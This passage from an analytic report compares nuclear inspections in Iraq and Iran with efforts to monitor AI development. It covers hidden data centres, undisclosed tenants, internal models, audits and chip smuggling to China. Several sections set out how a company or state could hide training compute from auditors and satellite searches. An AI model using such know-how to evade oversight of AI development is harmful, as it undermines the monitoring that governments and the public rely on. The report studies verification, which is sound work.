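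A few more months of inspections might have reduced the doubts, at least about factories. Inspectors had extraordinary powers to go anywhere at any time, which UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes as unlikely to be a model for future inspections. But they could not have found and checked off stocks that had ceased to exist in 1991.

### A watch factory, a desert project and a mountain

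Iran hid its enrichment work under several covers in succession.

| Site | Cover | Work began | Public exposure | Who exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalaye Electric | Watch factory | 1995 | February 2003, about 8 years | An exile group |
| Natanz | Anti-desertification project | 2001 | August 2002, 1 to 2 years | An exile group, possibly using leaked American intelligence |
| Fordow | Tunnels at a military base | 2007 by Iran's account, 2006 or earlier by satellite images | September 2009, 2 to 3 years or more | Western governments, after Iran had written to the IAEA |

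On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites at a press conference in Washington (see NDU Press, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, 2012). One was at Natanz in central Iran. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran nuclear update* (2003) says the group claimed that Iran had disguised the site as a project to stop the spread of desert, and that a front company called Kala Electric managed it.

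The group correctly identified Natanz as a nuclear site but mistakenly described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington bought satellite photographs and concluded from the buildings that the site was more likely a centrifuge enrichment plant. When the head of the IAEA visited in February 2003, he found a pilot plant almost ready to run and underground halls designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

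It is unclear how the exiles knew. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a specialist blog, argues that American intelligence had watched Iran dig two enormous holes at Natanz and told the IAEA, and that somebody passed the information to the exiles at about the same time. Reuters (2003) reported that the IAEA had not known of the site when the exiles named it. The blog's version would explain why the exiles were right about the site's location but wrong about its function, but the relevant files are still secret.

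The declaration rules that then applied to Iran did not require a state to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran could therefore argue that it did not yet have to declare Natanz.

Iran had no such excuse for Kalaye Electric, a workshop in the Tehran area that shared the front company's name. Iran Watch dates centrifuge research there to 1995. Iran Watch's *Kalaye Electric* reports that after the exiles named the workshop on 20 February 2003, Iran said it was a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge parts. Iran told the IAEA (2003) that all tests had been simulations and that no nuclear material had ever been there.

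When inspectors arrived in March, Iran kept them out of one building, saying it was used for storage and nobody had the keys, according to an IAEA report quoted by MideastWeb. That spring Iranian staff dismantled the centrifuge equipment and hid it at another site. When inspectors finally took samples in August, they found particles of enriched uranium even though the rooms had been heavily renovated.

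On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with imported uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* dates the tests from 1998 to 2002, while Iran Watch dates their start to 1999. The tests used only 1.9 kilograms of a uranium compound, too little for most kinds of accounting to detect. Dust collected on cloths had exposed the work, whereas satellite images would have shown only a workshop.

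Fordow, near Qom, was a smaller plant inside a mountain. Iran told the IAEA about it in a short letter on 21 September 2009, and four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching it. Iran had probably realised that they knew. It said it wanted a protected site in case somebody bombed Natanz, which later happened.

The size of Fordow undermined this explanation. It was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, around 6 percent of the number planned for Natanz. That was far too few to fuel a power station, but could have been enough to produce material for about one bomb a year. Iran and the IAEA also had a legal dispute. In 2003 Iran had accepted a newer rule that required it to declare a plant as soon as it decided to build one. Iran claimed to have withdrawn from that rule in 2007, but the IAEA did not accept that a state could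 withdraw on its own.

### Buried sites after the strikes

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 until February 2021, when it also ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops. They still visited the declared enrichment plants until 13 June 2025, when Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign. The United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

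The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) describes what followed. Iran agreed to procedures for new inspections in September 2025 but cancelled the agreement in November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a longer war. During the period the report covers, inspectors got into only one part of Iran's declared nuclear industry, the Bushehr power station.

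Iran's last known stock included an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, of which the IAEA had verified 432.9 kilograms. By the agency's measure, this uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and it would fit in a few trucks. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of such uranium within a month (IAEA 2026), but by late November 2026 it had been unable to check the uranium for 17 months.

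Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of this uranium, and images from March showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that March that he believed a significant amount of the uranium was at Isfahan. But satellite images cannot show whether the containers inside the tunnels are intact, or whether a truck coming out is carrying rubble or uranium.

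Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is an unusual case because Iran has declared its purpose but outsiders cannot find it. Usually they find a building and argue about what it is. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to see it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says only that the plant was "subjected to" attack.

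In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Inspectors had not reached the bombed sites by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

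Iran told the IAEA in February that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its essential security while it faced the threat of attack. Coe and Vaynman's argument applies especially well here, because a report on what had survived underground would also help anyone planning to bomb it again. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Iran is building a weapon. But few governments that remember the watch factory and the missing keys will believe Iran's assurances.

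Access alone may not settle the matter. If inspectors return and find less than 440.9 kilograms, Iran can say that the bombs destroyed the rest or buried it beyond reach, and that could easily be true. Iraq gave a similar but implausible explanation when it blamed rioters for its missing growth medium.

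## AI data centres built in the open: what can still be hidden, 2022 to 2026

Almost anybody can find the big AI data centres that companies have built since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, whereas inspectors cannot find an enrichment plant that Iran has declared. The largest data centres cover whole fields and use as much electricity as a city, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centres as costly to conceal. But the owner of a known site can still hide what the chips are doing, who is using them and how good the resulting models are.

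Most of this secrecy is commercial. A company hides a project from its competitors and from landowners who might raise their prices, but its bankers, its power supplier and usually its government know about it. A government hiding a project from other governments can order the bankers and the power supplier to keep quiet. The two kinds of project look much the same from outside the site.

### What the chips are doing

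The same AI chips can train a new model, run a finished one for customers (inference), test ideas for the next model or analyse intelligence for an army, depending on the program they are given. The Soviet reserve plants for biological weapons might have needed up to a year to start large-scale production, whereas a data centre operator could probably switch several thousand chips from serving customers to training within a day, without construction or new equipment. Electricity use would hardly change, because owners try to keep such expensive chips busy.

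Location is weak evidence of whether a data centre trains AI models or runs them for users. According to Brookings, chips that serve users in real time work best near those users, while training can happen almost anywhere. A huge site in an empty region is therefore somewhat more likely to be for training, but it could also serve users, since many would not notice a slightly slower answer.

Specialists disagree about whether inference has overtaken training across the industry, and an outsider looking at one building has less information than they do. In 2026 the International Energy Agency asserted that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference". The consultancy McKinsey had projected in December 2025 that inference would overtake training only from 2027, and in August 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI had called the trend unclear.

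Access to the company's records would help, but less than one might expect. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define the work that makes AI more capable, so that companies or lawmakers could limit the compute it uses. Under such a limit, companies would have a reason to relabel their research as safety work or product development. Relabelling would not get around a rule that counted everything an AI company does, but that rule would also restrict work that nobody wants to restrict. Westover and Sheffield settle for a narrower definition that errs on the side of counting too much.

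Some chips also do commercial and research work at the same time. When a company trains its next model on customers' conversations with its current one, the chips running those conversations earn money and produce training data.

### Claude and the Maven system

The best-known military use of a commercial AI model in 2026 involved Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The relationship was public: in 2024 Anthropic, Amazon and the defence contractor Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon then used Claude to analyse intelligence data through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Maven is a command and intelligence platform whose functions include helping officers find and choose targets.

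The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month.

How much Claude had to do with this is disputed. The press accounts say it sorted and analysed intelligence, which could mean anything from summarising reports to suggesting what to bomb. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. According to The Next Web, he also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children. If he did not know, someone studying the company's data centres could not have found out.

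By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove some of the limits on what Claude would do, and that Anthropic refused because it feared uses such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in September a federal appeals court declined to suspend the designation.

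Hegseth had wanted Claude gone by the end of August. In September *DefenseScoop* reported that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but the BBC's sources said Claude had still been analysing data the week before, according to *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (hronika.info, 2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), though he has an interest in saying so because Palantir sells Maven.

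In about eight months, an army at war replaced one commercial model with others from companies such as OpenAI and Google, without needing a new building. The example is limited evidence about chips, because American classified work normally runs on separate, specially approved systems, so soldiers were probably not sharing hardware with Claude's civilian users. But a less careful or more hurried state could run military and civilian work on the same machines.

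The Pentagon was keeping ordinary military secrets about a publicly known contract. Much of what outsiders learned about how deeply Claude was built into military systems came from the dispute between supplier and customer, which took place in public and in court. Hugo Junkers revealed the German aircraft plant in Russia for a similar reason. Reporters would have much less information if a government were on good terms with its AI supplier.

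Outsiders may also see a military purpose where there is little or none. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that Iran had hit the one in Bahrain for supporting American military and intelligence operations. A cloud data centre serves many customers at once, so the claim could have been true of a small part of the building and false of the rest. Amazon probably could not have disproved it without opening its customers' records.

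### Who is behind the building

In March 2025 three men offered Timothy Grosser, a doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his 250-acre farm. One said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not name it, say what it wanted to build or give his own name. He had a non-disclosure agreement, which Grosser refused to sign. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, reports that 18 of the 20 residents with similar offers signed contracts to sell. Five months passed before local officials said at a public meeting that somebody was considering the county for a data centre.

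NBC News, for which Kainz was writing, looked at more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. The agreements can bind even elected officials to secrecy. Matt Heinz, a county supervisor in Arizona, did not know that one covered him until a developer's spokesperson rang to accuse him of breaking it. In Farmington, Minnesota, according to an environmental group, planning had gone on for six months before residents knew that the project was a data centre.

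The companies' reasons are commercial, and the practice is now so common that an army that bought land through a shell company and swore the county attorney to secrecy would not stand out. Eric Bonds, a sociologist, found nondisclosure agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres, or about 81 percent. Even if every covert site had one, an agreement would be only about 1.24 times as likely at a covert site as at an ordinary one. An intelligence analyst who put the chance that a site was covert at 2 percent would raise it to only about 2.5 percent after finding an agreement.

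These arrangements seldom hide a project for long, though, because the developer has to tell the power company how much electricity it wants. By July 2025, the East Kentucky Power Cooperative's records included a new customer's request for enough transmission capacity to supply a 2.2-gigawatt data centre by 2031. That much power would run roughly 1.5 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Anyone who read the filing could see the project's purpose and size, but the customer's name was still secret when Kainz published her article in October.

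In Arizona the company's name came out too. Someone leaked the plans for "Project Blue", a $3.6 billion project near Tucson, to a local news site, and a county memo that NBC obtained through a records request named Amazon's cloud business as the company behind it. Tucson's council voted the project down. A records request does not always work. Kentucky law lets officials withhold documents about a business's possible location until the business has disclosed its interest, and they turned down requests from both a resident and NBC.

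### Tenants

Even when a data centre's owner is known, the users of its chips can stay hidden. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI studies large American sites using satellite pictures, permits and other documents. Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from cloud providers and sometimes keep their arrangements for a given site secret.

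Many smaller tenants share buildings. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) estimate that shared sites make up more than 90 percent of public data centres and hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They write that landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are. Shah and Feldman mainly worry that a Chinese tenant could tamper with an American neighbour's servers, but a tenant that its neighbours cannot identify is also hard for a foreign government to count.

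Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to many cloud customers, smaller developers and governments that attract less attention.

A cloud provider may not know who its customers are. In 2024 the American government proposed making cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI, much as banks must identify their depositors, but according to Shah and Feldman the proposal is effectively dead. A state can also use a model without renting any chips. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, as CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports. If Anthropic's account is right, someone was deceiving both the company and the US Navy.

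Chinese companies have had an ordinary reason to rent chips abroad. American export rules keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, but a Chinese developer could use them in someone else's data centre, for example in Malaysia, without importing anything. Renting chips this way gets round the rules, but it does not necessarily involve hiding anything. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have also been spending billions of dollars on their own sites across Southeast Asia.

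An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may change that. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This gives Chinese tenants a reason to rent through companies registered elsewhere, and landlords a reason not to check too closely who is renting. Enforcing the rule will depend on identifying the tenants, and the abandoned 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies collect some of that information.

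### Models that stay inside the company

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argued that the leaders of AI companies would keep their most advanced systems secret. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically any mental work as well as people.) Companies have a motive to do this, because they can use such a system to speed up their own research and gain nothing by telling competitors how well that is going.

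Companies do hold back models for months. In December 2026 Anthropic published a progress chart that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above the company's best public model.

AI progress can look very different when private models are counted as well as public ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave it training data, test scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with staff. On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,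 points out that somebody who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the report on trust. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This commercial reason is believable, but a company with something worse to hide could give the same one. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

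Small differences in wording between Anthropic's public and private reports can matter. In August its public report described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR had read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

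In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public version left out how close Anthropic's estimate was to two, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. This omission is closer to the Bismarck's declared tonnage, which left outsiders somewhat wrong about the size of a ship they knew existed, than to Gorbachev's denial that Biopreparat's weapons programme existed. However, Anthropic's published statement was consistent with its central estimate.

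Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and some of METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because the companies had been saying for months that research was accelerating. Many people had dismissed these statements as talk, and the evidence that would have made them convincing was hidden from outsiders.

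### How much compute the models took

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated on 4 December that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's models had typically been too high (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, and that laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret from competitors (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

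An earlier warning came in March 2025, when the business professor Ethan Mollick added a note to an article saying Anthropic had told him that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not in the 10²⁶ FLOP class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted the note on his blog.

A rough calculation shows what 10²⁶ operations means for a data centre. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that:

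10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

A site with 100,000 H100s would finish in 29 days. A company with a million H100s could finish in the same time using a tenth of them while the rest kept serving customers, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

The CIA once thought Soviet arms factories were more efficient than they were. People who overestimated the compute used to train Claude made the opposite mistake. They underestimated how efficiently Anthropic's researchers used compute, so they would have been watching for a training run larger than the real ones.

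The day after Kaplan's post, a forum commenter, backslashN (2026), worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that this was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a cluster too small to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, reasonably replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the strongest may well have used more. The figure also covers only the training of the finished model, and the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train it so efficiently presumably took a lot of compute too.

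### What business gives away

Kokotajlo's prediction looks less secure given what companies have published, whether by choice or because they had to. Kaplan's post was a response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had released the company's record of pretraining loss on 22 November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so a lower figure is better. Pachocki's chart ran from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model from that month. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the chart gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but saying that he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

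Voluntary disclosure is limited because the company chooses what to publish. Finances are harder to hide, because a company that wants to sell shares must publish accounts and can be sued if they mislead investors. Anthropic was preparing a share sale in 2026, and on 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

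Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Such spending is very good evidence of how much compute a company is using, but very poor evidence of what it is using it for. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending, so an investor reading the accounts could not tell whether the run had taken place.

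Permits and suppliers provide some of the detail. Epoch AI estimated the compute at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio partly from gas turbine permits. Its count of 110,000 advanced Nvidia chips at xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis relied partly on posts by Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Musk tends to announce large numbers, as Göring did, and such announcements are better evidence that a site exists than of its size.

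Employees are probably the biggest source of leaks. Engineers often move between AI companies, and they take with them a good idea of what their last employer was doing. Kokotajlo has written publicly about the dangers of AI since he left OpenAI, a freedom that Biopreparat's scientists did not have.

A government could cut off most of these sources of information by exempting a programme from publishing accounts, classifying its permits and stopping its staff from leaving. Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts because investors trade their shares, but an army's data centre has no shareholders and so would not need to. It would still need suppliers of chips and electricity, and the best way to hide it would be to make it look like another tenant of a company that does publish accounts.

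### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Outside evaluators began to gain internal access to AI companies in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff office space, company computers and nearly the same access as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The Allied inspectors in Germany never had comparable freedom, although General von Cramon had expected them to.

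The company invites the evaluators to judge the risks of its models. They might come across a secret military customer, but they are not looking for one. Finding out how a company divides its compute would require an audit designed for that purpose.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme that would amount to material accounting for chip-hours. A company would log every job on its chips with the user, the type of chip, the time and the data. It would sort the jobs into categories such as research that improves AI, work for customers and safety monitoring, and publish each category's share of compute every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result, and the company would describe a random sample of the jobs it had classed as not improving AI. In the paper's hypothetical example, 64 percent of the compute goes to research that improves AI and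 19 percent to customers.

An audit would leave some compute unaccounted for, as happened with Iraq's growth medium. Dean and Larsen are especially worried that a company could use compute that isn't on its books or describe research as something else. They think that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's compute, a company with a million H100s could leave 60,000 of them unaccounted for, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. An audit that accurate would show whether a company had slowed its research by half, but it could miss the training of a single model.

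To deceive auditors like these, a company would need many of its engineers to falsify records and keep the secret even after they left for other jobs. A state running its own programme would simply refuse to let the auditors in. If a company that had been open suddenly ended its evaluators' access, outsiders would have reason to wonder why, as Flerov did when nuclear physics disappeared from the American journals. But the company could also have fallen out with the evaluators, or found that their reports were helping a competitor.

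## Undeclared AI chips and sites: how much could go unseen

An auditor inside a company can check only the chips the company declares. To find out whether others exist, a foreign government would probably start with the factories, because few can make AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The government could estimate how many chips had left the factories, subtract those it could account for, and treat the rest as missing, much as inspectors in Iraq did with growth medium.

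### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten try this subtraction with figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since the totals match Epoch AI's other counts in that unit. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming a company. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace most of these chips to their owners, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

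This limit is less firm than it seems, because a chip's owner can be known when its location is not. The sites Epoch AI has identified hold only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. A company that openly owns two million chips could put 50,000 of them in a secret building, and the subtraction would not reveal it. The production figure is also an estimate. If it were 3 percent too low, about 600,000 chips would be missing from the calculation.

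Chip makers could make chips harder to hide by storing a secret key in each one that lets it prove roughly where it is. Inspectors would not need to enter the building, and the owner would reveal only the general area. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### The smuggling estimates

The United States banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, and a black market grew in response. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at that time and a third of China's.

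Epoch AI examined both ends of the trade. On the export side, it collected twelve alleged diversions from court documents and news investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of equipment to a front company, though in the indictment they explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. Comparing the two figures is a small-scale form of material accounting, and as usual with that method, it can't show whether the missing 50,000 are in China or in a warehouse. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them were smuggled.

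The known cases are only part of the trade, so Epoch AI had to guess what share of it anyone had detected. Its middle value was about 25 percent, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range was 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The estimated total depends heavily on this guess. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total is 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and under 190,000 at 80 percent.

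Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers there advertise, and in 2024 American reporters found between 70 and 100 of them. Epoch AI multiplied an assumed number of dealers by an assumed yearly volume per dealer, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its middle estimate was 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the export-side evidence.

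The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent, because some cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI also averaged them, which it acknowledges narrows the range. The real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two earlier estimates were lower. The think tank CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended that figure through 2025. Epoch AI has converted all three estimates to H100-equivalents:

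| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total, with 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The yearly figures are medians, so they do not add up to the totals. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its dealer estimate, so the rough agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

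Checks by the seller can fail too. One broker's order, worth about $120 million, was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nonetheless lists those chips as diverted.

The Chinese government may know where smuggled chips are, and many probably run in ordinary commercial data centres. But they would suit an undeclared site because no exporter's records would lead to it. There are also enough of them for a large training run. At the efficiency assumed earlier for such a run, 660,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in less than five days.

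### How much compute China has

An outsider needs a good figure for the total to notice missing chips, and the published totals for China are hard to compare. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives 4.6 million AI accelerators in China at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. Epoch AI's figures imply a Chinese total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, even with smuggled chips included.

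Both could be right if the average accelerator in China has about 40 percent of the power of an H100. Many of the accelerators there are certainly weak. Nvidia designed the H20, for example, to comply with the export rules, and Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s with the combined power of about 220,000 H100s.

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) uses a third measure, putting projected Chinese capacity at more than 750 exaFLOPS, or 750 billion billion operations a second. That would equal about 750,000 H100s at the precision common in training, or about 375,000 at 8-bit precision, where an H100 is about twice as fast. The projection may also include unbuilt sites.

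ChinaTalk argues that such wide variation should push the American government to make cloud companies identify their customers. That would help identify Chinese customers who rent chips abroad but would do little about chips inside China. If analysts are unsure of China's total by half a million H100-equivalents, they cannot use that total to detect 100,000 at an undeclared site.

Chips made in China are especially hard to track, because a Chinese factory can deliver to a Chinese data centre without leaving any record abroad. Export rules have limited these factories mainly by denying them the best equipment, but that limit may not last. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had secretly built a prototype of a machine that prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, a kind that only ASML sells. The prototype filled most of a factory floor in Shenzhen. At least one of the former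 ASML engineers recruited for the work had an identity card in a false name. The machine had been finished early that year but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

China had therefore hidden the finished machine for months. A whole factory would be much harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a covert factory cannot currently make frontier chips. They also think that even if smaller covert factories became possible, they would be easier to find than the data centres they supplied. A more likely problem is a known factory that makes more chips than outsiders think.

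### Finding data centres from above

Epoch AI's survey used permits and satellite pictures to confirm sites that public sources and earlier research had already suggested. Because it looked only for large sites, its 15 percent coverage of the world's chips does not measure how many sites a determined search would miss. The survey's reliance on existing leads matters more, because a secret site would have no press release or public permit to start the search. An analyst would have to find it in satellite pictures of the whole country.

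The best clue in the pictures is cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this clue fades as sites get smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | How unusual it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres |
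| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units next to a 12-metre container | Similar units serve 43% of American commercial buildings |

Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore a good sign of a data centre. It isn't conclusive, because 3 percent of the millions of smaller commercial buildings is still a large number, although most of their towers are probably modest rooftop units.

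Joshua Clymer wrote a program to classify buildings as data centres or something else. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample was small, and the test did not include owners who were trying to fool the program.

A perfect record on real data centres also doesn't show how often such a program would mistake something else for one. If a country had 50,000 large industrial buildings and the program wrongly flagged only 1 percent of them, analysts would have 500 false alarms to investigate.

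Power companies' records could shorten the list of candidate buildings because, unlike most offices and shops, a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories also run around the clock. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, enough for about 75,000 H100s. Worldwide, perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, and this is probably an undercount because it omits many Chinese sites. A government hiding a data centre would also not hand over its power companies' records.

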